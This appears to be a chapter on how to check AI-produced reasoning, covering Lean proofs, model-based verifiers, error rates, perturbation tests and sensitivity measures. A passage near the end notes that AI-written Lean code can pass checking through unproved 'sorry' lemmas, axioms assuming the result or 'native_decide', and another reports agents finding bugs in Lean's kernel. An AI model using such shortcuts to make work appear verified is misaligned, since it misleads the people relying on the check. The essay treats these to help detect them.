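A residual measures how far a candidate answer is from satisfying a problem's conditions, and a program can compute it without knowing the solution. Some reasoning problems allow the same check. For example, a puzzle might ask for an expression equal to 24 that uses the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 exactly once each. A few lines of code can evaluate any candidate and confirm that it follows the rules, which is enough to show that it solves the puzzle, however the model found it.

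The size of a miss is less informative in reasoning than in numerical work. If the target is 24, the expression $(8-3)\times(8-3)$ misses by only 1, but the solution $8/(3-8/3)$ has a different structure, and the near miss gives no hint of it. For a linear system, the condition number converts a small residual into a limit on the error. Without a counterpart to the condition number for reasoning, only a residual of zero is informative.

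Substitution also requires a candidate solution. If a model answers that a puzzle has no solution, its claim covers every possible expression, so evaluating one of them can't confirm it. The checking program also takes the conditions as given, so it can't detect that the user mistyped a number.

When the answer is a computer program, people usually check it by running it on test inputs, but this covers only the inputs they try. The top entries in the QR factorization competition passed every test and still failed on new cases. A proof can cover every input. An AI system with no special training in theorem proving rewrote the compression library zlib in the proof language Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the system then proved it correct for every possible input, as Lean's creator de Moura (2026) reported in *Lean*.

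### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant such as Lean or Coq takes a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement holds in every case it covers.

If the kernel rejects the proof, the user learns where the problem is but not how large it is. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a team of AI agents called Aria proved 4,257 lemmas in Coq in about 16 days. After each rejection, one agent received the error message and the open goal, then revised and resubmitted the proof until Coq accepted it or the attempts ran out.

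The number of open goals doesn't measure how far a proof is from being finished. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing argument. A file that states a famous conjecture with only `sorry` as its proof has one gap, and so does a file with a thousand finished lines and one easy inequality still to prove. A rejected proof also doesn't show that the statement is false, since a different proof might succeed.

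Backward error is a closer counterpart than distance. A flawed proof is often a correct proof of a slightly different statement, such as one with an extra assumption. But there is no general way to measure how much the statement has changed. The extra assumption might hold in every case anyone cares about, or it might exclude all the difficult ones.

A certificate also depends on the checker. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel. Two kernel problems led to public reports in August 2026. A bug of this kind could let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also proved it consistent. The proof rules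 out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but the compiler that builds it could still have a bug. Another of the four is a Rust version of con-leche, which reduces that risk because two different compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

Until recently, the main obstacle was writing the formal proof. Feng, Trinh and colleagues chose not to rely on Lean for a December 2025 project, partly because only a tiny proportion of the research literature had been formalized (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). By November 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offered instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model could use to verify their own results.

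Formal proofs can be hard to read. An AI system solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave the proof in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a prose version, which a person wrote with a lot of help from ChatGPT and then checked by hand. Lean's kernel verified the formal proof but not the prose version.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Someone has to translate the original problem into the formal statement that the kernel checks, and the translation can change the problem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$. A careless translation therefore lets Lean prove that there are two different numbers $x$ and $y$ with $x - y = 0$. The proof is valid for Lean's subtraction, but the claim is false for ordinary subtraction, which the user was asking about.

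*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists other errors that an automatic translation can make, such as dropping an assumption, reversing an implication or weakening the conclusion. A formal proof can also bypass the step in question. If an argument goes from $a$ to $b$ and then from $b$ to $c$, a proof that $a$ implies $c$ does not show that either step was sound.

Their system uses Lean to check individual steps of a proof written in ordinary language, and it first asks a language model to score how faithful each translation is:

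$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \cdot S_{\text{conc}}} \cdot S_{\text{hol}}$$

The three scores on the right run from 0 to 1 and cover the assumptions, the conclusion and the overall meaning. If a translation omits one of two assumptions and is otherwise perfect, $S$ is about 0.71. The system revises translations that score too low. This safeguard is sensible, but it makes the result depend again on a model's judgment.

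Even a faithful translation can lead to the wrong theorem. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, correctly solved problem 75 as it appeared on a website that collects Erdős's problems. The website had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Feng and colleagues learned from outside experts that Erdős had misstated it there.

### Verification by a model

Where there is no formal proof, a second model can check an argument written in ordinary language. The simplest method is to ask it for an overall verdict, such as "correct" or a score between 0 and 1. The verdict doesn't show which steps the model examined or what it assumed.

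Step-level verifiers divide an argument into parts and judge each one. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), a model must write out the missing details of every step and support each outside theorem with a proof or a precise source. The verifier accepts the proof only if every step passes. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) rewrites an answer as a sequence of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change between states needs a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem, so a hidden assumption appears as an unjustified change.

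These methods check each step against the ones before it. If the argument starts by misreading "at most" as "at least", every later step can still be valid. Theoria has a separate judge for the initial state, but Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that subtle misreadings can get past it.

Checking more steps also creates more opportunities for false alarms. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) gives its validator two error rates for each premise, one for rejecting supported premises and one for accepting unsupported ones. Its proof that no unsupported premise can influence the answer assumes a validator that makes no mistakes. If a verifier wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, independently of each other, a sound proof with 50 steps passes with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%.

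### What a pass is worth

Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are correct. Suppose the verifier passes a share $s$ of the correct candidates and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Then $\pi s$ of all candidates are correct and pass, while $(1-\pi)f$ are wrong and pass. The precision, which is the share of passed candidates that are correct, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

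Precision is 1 minus the selective risk. Here are the results for 1,000 candidates and a verifier that passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones:

| Correct candidates | Correct and passed | Wrong and passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The verifier is equally good in all three rows. Its precision falls because there are more wrong candidates to let through. Dividing the correct passes by the wrong ones makes the relationship clearer:

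$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{s}{f}$$

A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by $s/f$, which is 9 for this verifier. Reaching 90% precision when only 2% of candidates are correct would require a factor of 441. To achieve that, a verifier that passed 90% of correct answers could pass only about one in 490 wrong answers.

Someone using the verifier usually doesn't know $\pi$, just as the constant $\beta$ in the saturation assumption is not available to a quadrature program. $\pi$ is low for problems beyond a model's competence, so a pass gives the least assurance on the problems where the user most needs it.

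Many systems also revise an answer until the verifier accepts it. If each wrong version independently has a 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten wrong versions passes 65% of the time. In practice the versions resemble each other, so the true figure could be quite different, but repeated attempts still give a wrong answer more chances to pass.

### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

DeepMind's experience with Aletheia shows how low precision can be on open problems. In December 2025 the team ran the agent on all 700 problems that the Erdős website still listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language, and this verifier passed 212 responses. Human mathematicians then assessed them. They found 12 too ambiguous to grade, which left 200:

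| Assessment | Responses | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the intended problem (included in the 63) | 13 | 6.5% |

These numbers put a lower limit on the verifier's error rate. If each problem produced one candidate, at most 637 of the 700 were wrong, because 63 were technically correct. The verifier passed at least 137 of the wrong candidates, which is at least 21% of them and more than twice the rate in the example above.

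The other 50 technically correct solutions answered questions that Erdős had not meant to ask, and many of them were trivial. In some cases, the problem statement on the website was faulty. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings, and Aletheia, which didn't have the website's definitions, chose the wrong one. A better verifier of the same kind would not have rejected these answers, because their reasoning was sound.

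The 13 remaining solutions cover 1.9% of the 700 problems. If the verifier rejected no others like them, a solution that passed it had a 6.5% chance of being useful, up from about 2% before the check. Only five of the 13 appeared to be new, and the rest were already in the literature. According to Feng and colleagues, the longest and hardest part was finding out whether a solution addressed the intended problem and whether one already existed. They note that formal verification can't help with either question.

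### Aletheia and OpenAI on FirstProof

Two months later, DeepMind tried two newer versions of Aletheia, called A and B, on the ten *First Proof* problems (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*). Both returned candidate proofs for the same six problems and nothing for the other four. At least two academic mathematicians assessed each problem and counted a proof as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions.

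| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | No output | No output |

The headline result of six problems solved out of ten counts the better of two candidates for each problem, which the team chose using its own expertise. Someone with only agent A would have received four correct proofs and two bad ones. Someone with only agent B would have received five correct proofs, if problem 8 counts, and one answer to a different question. A user with both agents but no expert would have had no reliable way to choose between the two proofs of problem 7.

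Agent A's attempt at problem 7 depends on the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. The proof assumes that this number must be even if the space has a certain kind of symmetry, but the justification works only if the space is finite in a suitable sense, which the proof doesn't establish. Besides using Aletheia's own verifier, the team had a second model review each proof like a journal referee. The second model rated this proof fixable and revised it, but the error remained. Problem 7 also took about ten times as much computation as the team had seen before, partly because it took more rounds to pass the verifier. This might have served as a warning, although agent B's proof of the same problem was correct.

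The results table records "No output" both for runs that ended with the message "No solution found" and for runs that ran out of time. At least one missing answer was a real rejection, because the reviewing model judged agent B's candidate for problem 3 to be wrong. A time-out shows that the agent didn't solve the problem within its budget, but it doesn't involve any judgment that an answer was unreliable.

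Overall, 9 of the 12 candidates were correct, compared with 31.5% technically correct on the Erdős problems. The improvement can't be attributed to the problems alone, because the February agents had better underlying models and better scaffolding (the software that organizes the model's calls). The sample is also small, at 12 candidates for six problems.

OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged that at least five of them, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. It had also believed its proof of problem 2, but changed its mind in less than a week because of the organizers' commentary and outside mathematicians' analysis. The results don't show what the model could have done alone, because staff selected the best of several attempts for some problems and sometimes asked the model to expand a proof after expert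 feedback.

OpenAI's likely successes included problems 4 and 6, which Aletheia had left unanswered. The missing answers were therefore evidence about Aletheia's competence, not about whether current AI could solve the problems.

The organizers did not grade this first round themselves. They designed the next one as a formal benchmark and, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), tested and graded four systems.

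### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release was much larger. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew within a day over a sign error had no Lean code.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, far below the error rates on the Erdős problems, but this counts only errors that someone had found. For 99% of the 372 published results to be correct, the screening could have let through wrong results on no more than about four of the more than 3,600 other problems the model attempted, a false pass rate of about one in a thousand. Nobody has measured a rate that low for a model-based verifier on research problems, but formal proof can achieve it if the formal statement is right.

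Readers still need to examine AI-written Lean code before they rely on it. If one lemma is left unproved with `sorry`, Lean still accepts everything that depends on it. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the result, or use `native_decide`, which hands part of the checking to the compiler. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examined a smaller release and found none of these shortcuts in its ten main files. Searching for them is easy to automate, but someone who understands both the formal statement and the intended theorem has to compare the two. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on the October collection, according to Xena.

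### Error rates of recent verifiers

Several groups have measured how often model-based verifiers make mistakes. Sun collected 21 proofs from the first round of *First Proof*, including Aletheia's and OpenAI's; experts had found 11 valid and 10 flawed. A verifier got credit for a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Verifier | Flawed proofs missed, of 10 | Valid proofs rejected, of 11 |
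|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, overall verdict | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, overall verdict | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Sun's step-level system | 0 | 3 |

All three comparison methods repeatedly accepted agent A's flawed proof of problem 7, and only Sun's system rejected it. However, Sun's system also rejected agent B's correct proof of that problem, because agent B hadn't stated that the groups in question are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. Specialists in the field take this for granted.

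Sun's system missed none of the ten flawed proofs, which is encouraging, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If only 2% of candidates were correct, the system's precision could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The test proofs had also been public for some time. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or gaps, and Sun suspects that the model's training had included discussions of these problems.

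Larger tests show a clearer but smaller advantage for checking step by step. Wang and colleagues asked systems to either identify the first wrong step in a proof or say that the proof was correct. On 350 olympiad problems, their Lean-assisted system was right 81.4% of the time, against 72.3% for a model that judged the proof directly. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%.

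Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 arguments. Theoria caught 90 of the errors, and a model giving an overall verdict caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where Theoria caught 29 of 32 and the model caught 20. On arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems, the two methods did equally well.

Errors that a model makes on its own seem harder to catch than planted ones. In another test, on 185 expert-level questions, Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key, a precision of 91%. The model that wrote the original answers had already been right on 155 of the 185 questions, or 84%. Theoria certified 97 of those 155 questions ($s$ = 63%) and 8 of the 30 on which the model had been wrong ($f$ = 27%). If only half of the original answers had been correct, the same rates would have given a precision of 70%. The answer key may contain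 mistakes, so the true value of $f$ could be lower. Two models that gave each answer an overall score did about as well as Theoria, with 97 and 98 correct among their 105 highest-scoring answers.

A verifier can also become less reliable as it keeps checking the same proof. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system entered in the second *First Proof* round, in which one model writes a proof and another criticizes it. Because the critic remembers earlier rounds of criticism, a fresh copy without that memory must also approve the proof. On problem 10, the first critic accepted seven successive versions, but the fresh critic rejected all seven. The human referees also judged the solution incomplete.

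The referees judged six of ProofCouncil's nine submissions correct up to minor revisions. Its critic had rejected one of these, on problem 3, at every stage. The critic made the opposite mistake on problem 8, accepting a proof that relied on a technical claim the proof's references didn't support. When Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5-Pro the same proof to review, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions after seeing the human solution, and after reading the referees' reports it agreed that the central claim had no proof. Neither the human solution nor the reports would have been available at answer time.

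## Can reasoning problems have a condition number?

A condition number for reasoning would measure how much the answer can change when the problem changes slightly. To compute one, a user would need a measure of distance between problems, a measure of distance between answers, and a set of changes to the problem that should not affect the answer.

### What has to be defined first

The difference between two matrices is easy to measure because their entries are numbers, but text has no such natural distance. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, measures a change to a word problem by the share of its characters that no longer match. By this measure, replacing "at most" with "at least" in a 150-character problem changes less than 2% of the text but can change the answer. A thorough paraphrase may change half the characters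 without changing the answer. Golsefid therefore uses separate checks for meaning.

Answers are also hard to compare. We can subtract one number from another, but two proofs, or a "yes" and a "no", are either the same or different. The condition number is defined as a limit as the change in the data shrinks toward zero, but the smallest possible change to a sentence is one character.

Changes that are certain to preserve a problem's answer are surprisingly hard to find. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, examined six published ways of rewriting multiple-choice exam questions. In an AI-assisted audit of 100 questions under a strict criterion, every rewrite of two kinds passed, as did 61 of the 100 that added a red herring. Every rewrite of the other three kinds failed. Hu and colleagues call these pass/fail labels preliminary, but a rewrite that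 alters the task makes any later measurement hard to interpret.

A formal check is possible if someone has already solved the problem. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, start from a physics formula and add a quantity that doesn't appear in it. A computer algebra system confirms that the quantity is absent from the formula, so changing its value can't change the answer.

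### Three kinds of sensitivity

A small change in a reasoning problem's data can change the correct answer. A carpenter can cut four 2.5-metre boards from a 10-metre plank, but only three boards of 2.51 metres. This sensitivity is a property of the problem, like the condition number of a matrix. A model that answers "four" in both cases is less sensitive to the data than it should be.

A model can also change its answer when a problem is reworded, even if the correct answer stays the same. That change comes from the model, so it resembles an unstable numerical algorithm more than a sensitive problem. A better model might help, whereas more accurate data would not.

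Finally, the computation can be sensitive to rounding. A model performs billions of arithmetic operations with limited precision, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, so the same prompt can produce slightly different internal values.

### Rounding errors inside a model

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, apply the numerical definition to rounding. A language model converts the words of a prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. Many layers of computation turn these into a final internal vector, which determines the probabilities for the next word. Let $x$ be the embedding, $f(x)$ the final vector and $v$ a direction of length 1. The directional condition number is

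$$\kappa(f,x,v) = \|J(x)\,v\| \;\approx\; \frac{\|f(x+\epsilon v) - f(x)\|}{\epsilon}$$

Here $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$, and $\epsilon$ is a small step. The expression on the right is a finite-difference estimate. The program moves the embedding slightly and divides the change in the final vector by the length of the step. This measures sensitivity only in the chosen direction, whereas the usual condition number measures it in the worst direction.

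Islam and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, open models from Meta and OpenAI. They took prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, using 100 from each set for Llama and 10 for GPT-OSS. They did most of the calculations in 32-bit arithmetic, which carries about seven significant digits.

The result depended on the size of the step, and Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the constant regime, rounding removes the change, so the final vector is bit-for-bit unchanged. In the chaotic regime, the change survives and rounding errors grow through the layers. With $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$, directions with very different true sensitivities showed similar growth. In the signal-dominated regime, the change outweighs the rounding errors. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the more sensitive directions produced larger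 changes, as the derivatives predict.

They also moved the embedding in a series of tiny steps and calculated the instability at each step, again dividing the change by the step length.

| Model | Prompts | Median instability | Mean instability | Largest total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.0146 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.0001 |
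| GPT-OSS-20B | TruthfulQA | 0 | 263,000 | 0.0003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | 0 | 676,000 | 0.0003 |

The means are so large because they come from dividing small jumps by far smaller steps. Suppose each step has length $10^{-12}$, and one step in a hundred moves the vector by 0.00001 while the others don't move it. The median ratio of movement to step length is then 0 and the mean is 100,000, although the vector has hardly moved.

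A single estimate of this kind can be a poor measure of the model's true sensitivity. In one direction, the estimate was above 900, but the maximum implied by the derivatives is 615. The excess came from rounding, and averaging 100 runs with a little random noise brought the estimate down to about 600.

Rounding matters most when two possible next words are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie for the prompt "The capital of France is" and moved the embedding by about $10^{-8}$ over a grid of points. The most likely word changed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time. In a long chain of reasoning, one changed word could change the rest of the solution.

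But the study measures changes in an internal vector and does not test whether those changes predict wrong answers. Islam and colleagues suggest that rounding causes many failures in systems of several cooperating models, but they did not run such a system. Their results bear on whether a model's output is reproducible, but do not show whether a problem is beyond its competence.

### Errors that grow from step to step

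A small mistake early in a chain of reasoning can also grow. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) bounds this growth using the norms of the derivative matrices that connect each step to later ones. In the simplest case, each step depends only on the previous one and multiplies its error by $c$. An error made ten steps before the end is then multiplied by $c^{10}$, which is about 1,000 for $c = 2$ and 0.001 for $c = 0.5$.

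They tested the bound on small models fine-tuned for graph problems of up to six steps, such as finding a shortest path. The bound grew with the actual error. For one model it was about 8 times the increase in error it was meant to limit, but for the other two it was between 100,000 and a million times that increase. Training methods that lowered the amplification factor also improved accuracy, so the factor is useful to developers. The bound can't serve as a warning, because computing it requires the correct intermediate steps.

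### Irrelevant details

Mishra and colleagues examine changes that a user could make. Their benchmark has 155 families of four prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. The prompts in one family give an object's mass and speed, mention the area of the laboratory floor and ask for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly answers 36 joules for all four floor areas, but the probability it assigns to that answer is 2.8 times lower for the largest floor than for the smallest.

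They measure sensitivity as the largest drop in log-probability:

$$S = \max_j \bigl[\log p(y^* \mid x_0) - \log p(y^* \mid x_j)\bigr]$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $x_0$ the base prompt and $x_j$ one of the other three. They call a family sensitive if $S$ is at least 0.5, meaning the probability falls by a factor of at least 1.65. Of 140 families, 70 were sensitive for Qwen and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 25 for both. If the measure described the problems alone, the two lists should have been much more alike.

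Computing $S$ requires the correct answer, so a user can't calculate it for a new problem. Mishra and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict from Qwen's internal activations whether a family would be sensitive. The probe's discrimination was 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a simpler predictor based on how spread out the model's next-word probabilities were, but the sample was too small to establish that the difference was real. When they held out a whole area of physics, they could not establish that the probe still worked. Even a perfect probe of this kind would not identify wrong answers, because it predicts sensitivity and a sensitive family may have four correct answers.

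Irrelevant text can also change the answers themselves. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. It hardly affected how consistently a model answered when asked the same version five times, so repeating the prompt would not have revealed the damage. Comparing answers between the two versions would have revealed some of it, because accuracy can't fall by 12 points unless at least 12% of the answers change.

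The effect depends on the amount and type of irrelevant text. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated sentences into mathematics problems. Small numbers of sentences without numerals did little harm, but those with numerals did more. On problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition, one such sentence lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 88.7% to 87.3%. When there were twice as many inserted sentences as original ones, accuracy fell to 80.7%. A single sensitivity score for a model would therefore depend heavily on which changes the tester chose.

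### Changes in wording

Stronger models perform well on ordinary paraphrases. Golsefid tested four models on 100 school mathematics problems and several thousand altered versions. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the original problems. It scored almost as high on paraphrases, with 0.965 on a scale that gives larger changes more weight.

A small change in average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 76.3% to 73.7%. Answers that go from right to wrong may be offset by others that go from wrong to right, so the study also reports a separate rate for each direction.

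Changes in logical form are harder for models than paraphrases. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites questions using double negatives, contrapositives ("if A then B" becomes "if not B then not A") and similar changes. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but its answers were consistent across all versions in only 60.3% of question families. Turning on its reasoning mode raised consistency to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 reached 86.6% and did not improve overall with reasoning.

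Hu and colleagues looked for the internal conditions under which a rewrite turns a right answer wrong. They measured the correct option's lead over its nearest rival before the rewrite, the size of the internal change the rewrite caused, and the factor by which that change grew or shrank between two layers. This factor is something like a condition number for one particular rewrite.

Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but failed on 193 of their 2,394 rewrites. The three measurements combined predicted these failures with a discrimination of 0.953, against 0.869 for the lead alone. But on a different set of questions, the combined score reached 0.926, against 0.956 for the lead alone, and it predicted failures in 10% of cases, four times the actual rate. All of this work starts from questions that the model answered correctly, so it can't show whether the measurements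 would detect an answer that was wrong from the start.

### An error region that includes sensitivity

Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, incorporates sensitivity into an error region. Suppose a model reads a medical report and assigns probabilities to phrases such as "urgent review". The user wants the probability that the patient needs urgent care, which may differ. Dixon treats the phrase probability as an instrument reading. The observation kernel relates the true state to this reading, and Dixon uses reference cases to learn how to invert it.

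The inversion can magnify errors. Let $q$ be the probability of the urgent state and $\xi = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ its log-odds, and suppose the model's phrase probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k\xi}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \xi = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $k = 1$, the phrase probability $p$ equals $q$, so a rise in $p$ from 50% to 51% means the same rise in $q$. If $k = 0.05$, the model's phrases hardly vary with the patient's condition, and the same rise in $p$ means that $q$ has risen from 50% to 69%. On the log-odds scale, an error in reading $p$ produces an error twenty times as large in $q$.

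Dixon's main theorem gives a region that contains the true $\xi$ with at least a chosen probability. When its error limits hold, its width is at most

$$C\,(4a + 2b + \delta)$$

Here $a$ bounds the error in the learned relation between the state and the reading, $b$ bounds the noise in the new reading, and $\delta$ covers any probabilities that the model's provider does not return. The constant $C$ describes the conditioning of the inversion and is about $4/k$ near even odds in the example. With $a = 0.01$, $b = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0$, the width is at most 0.32 for $k = 1$, or a region from about 46% to 54%. For $k = 0.05$ the bound is 6.4, or a region from about 4% to 96%, so the user learns almost nothing.

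Of all these proposals, this one comes closest to a numerical error bound. But the user must have a fixed list of possible states, reference cases whose probabilities come from a source other than the model, and valid values for $a$ and $b$ beforehand. The model, the prompts and the type of evidence must also stay the same.

In simulations that met these conditions, the region contained the true value at least 99% of the time in all 81 settings, against a target of 95%. Dixon also tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini on artificial financial scenarios with known probabilities. Learning the inversion from reference cases reduced the average discrepancy by more than three quarters. Regions with a 90% target, built by a different method, covered 94 and 90 of 100 test cases. Nobody has such reference probabilities for an open mathematics problem, and even if they did, the region would limit the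 error in a probability without showing that a proof was correct.

### Counting the rewrites that change the answer

A user without reference cases can still test a model with rewrites. The user asks the original question, gets the answer $y_0$, then asks $n$ versions with the same meaning and gets $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The estimate is the share of rewrites that change the answer:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{number of rewrites with } y_i \neq y_0}{n}$$

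In one of Mishra and colleagues' problems, a force of 20 newtons acts at 60 degrees on a 0.4-metre lever, and the task is to find the torque. The correct answer is $0.4 \times 20 \times \sin 60° = 6.93$ newton-metres. Suppose a model answers 6.93 to the original and to six of ten rewrites, and 8 to the other four. Then $\hat{s} = 4/10$, or 40%.

All eleven versions have the same correct answer, so at least four of the model's answers must be wrong. If 6.93 is correct, four are wrong; if 8 is correct, seven are; and if neither is correct, all eleven are. The user can work this out without knowing the correct answer. In general, if the most common answer appears $c$ times among $N$ versions, at least $N - c$ answers are wrong. This guarantees a lower limit on the number of errors, but to trust an answer, a user needs an upper limit, as in an a posteriori error bound.

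Ten rewrites also give only a rough estimate. If they are a random sample of possible rewrites, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 17% to 69%.

Now suppose that a model answers 8 to the original and to all ten rewrites. Then $\hat{s} = 0$, but every answer is wrong. Llama did this on the four versions that Mishra and colleagues used, which mentioned the torque of an unrelated wrench:

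| Irrelevant torque in the prompt | Qwen's answer | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 13.86 | 8 |
| 6.9 | 6.84 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 14 | 8 | 8 |

Both models were wrong every time. Qwen's answer changed in all three rewrites, so the test would have revealed the error. Llama's answer of 8 is $0.4 \times 20$, which leaves out the angle. A model that makes this mistake for every wording passes the test, however many rewrites the user tries.

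The test can also produce false alarms. If the program that writes the new versions changes the meaning of one in ten, a perfect model will appear to fail on about 10% of them. In Golsefid's study, automatic checks rejected 21% of the generated versions.

A model can also answer a question correctly but get harder versions of it wrong. On the logical reformulations, GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent in 39.7% of the families, but only 1.1% of its answers to the base questions were wrong. If a user had treated any inconsistency as a warning about the base answer, at least 97% of the warnings would have been false alarms, assuming each family has one base question. A higher threshold for inconsistency would reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

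### Stability is not correctness

The main objection to all these measures is that an answer can be stable and wrong. A program that prints "8" in response to every question is perfectly stable. Golsefid found the same weakness in real models by testing them on questions with impossible premises as well as on reworded problems. The three commercial models handled the rewording well, but they pointed out the impossible premises only 7 to 8% of the time. Otherwise they usually carried out the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model on the original problems, pointed them out 47% of the time.

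A numerical analyst could reply that a condition number is meant to be used together with a residual. The equations $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$ have a condition number of 1, the best possible value, but $(5, 5)$ is still a wrong solution, and only the residual shows this. By the same reasoning, a user should combine the rewrite test with a check of the answer. Recomputing the torque with the angle included would catch Llama's error on the first version.

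The reply is correct, but it helps less with reasoning than with linear systems. For linear systems, a theorem justifies multiplying the residual by the condition number, but no such theorem connects the share of changed answers with a verifier's score, so their product has no meaning. If an exact check is available, such as substituting the answer into a puzzle's rules or checking a Lean proof of the right statement, the user can accept an answer that passes even if the model fails on every rewrite of the problem.

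The rewrite test is therefore most useful when the only available check is fallible. Many changed answers are a good reason to look more closely, even if a verifier has approved the original answer. If none change, the user has ruled out one kind of failure but still depends on the verifier to catch a mistake the model makes every time.

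## Do more thinking and more samples work like adaptive refinement?

A system built around a reasoning model can follow the same plan as adaptive quadrature. It gets one answer with little computation and another with more, and treats disagreement as a sign of error. If the answers agree, it stops. Otherwise it draws more samples, lets the model reason for longer or passes the question to a stronger model. The system can do all this without knowing the correct answer. But as in quadrature, the method relies on the saturation assumption that the answer with more computation is closer to the truth.

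### Ways to measure disagreement

In a majority vote, the system asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common final answer. The model chooses its words with some randomness, so its answers can differ. The agreement is the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers or option letters, but harder to count when they are sentences.

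Semantic entropy groups sentences by meaning. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, describe a simple version. The system draws $k$ answers, and a small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another compares them in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other with a probability above 0.5. If the $m$ groups contain shares $p_1, \dots, p_m$ of the answers, the entropy is

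$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{m} p_c \log p_c$$

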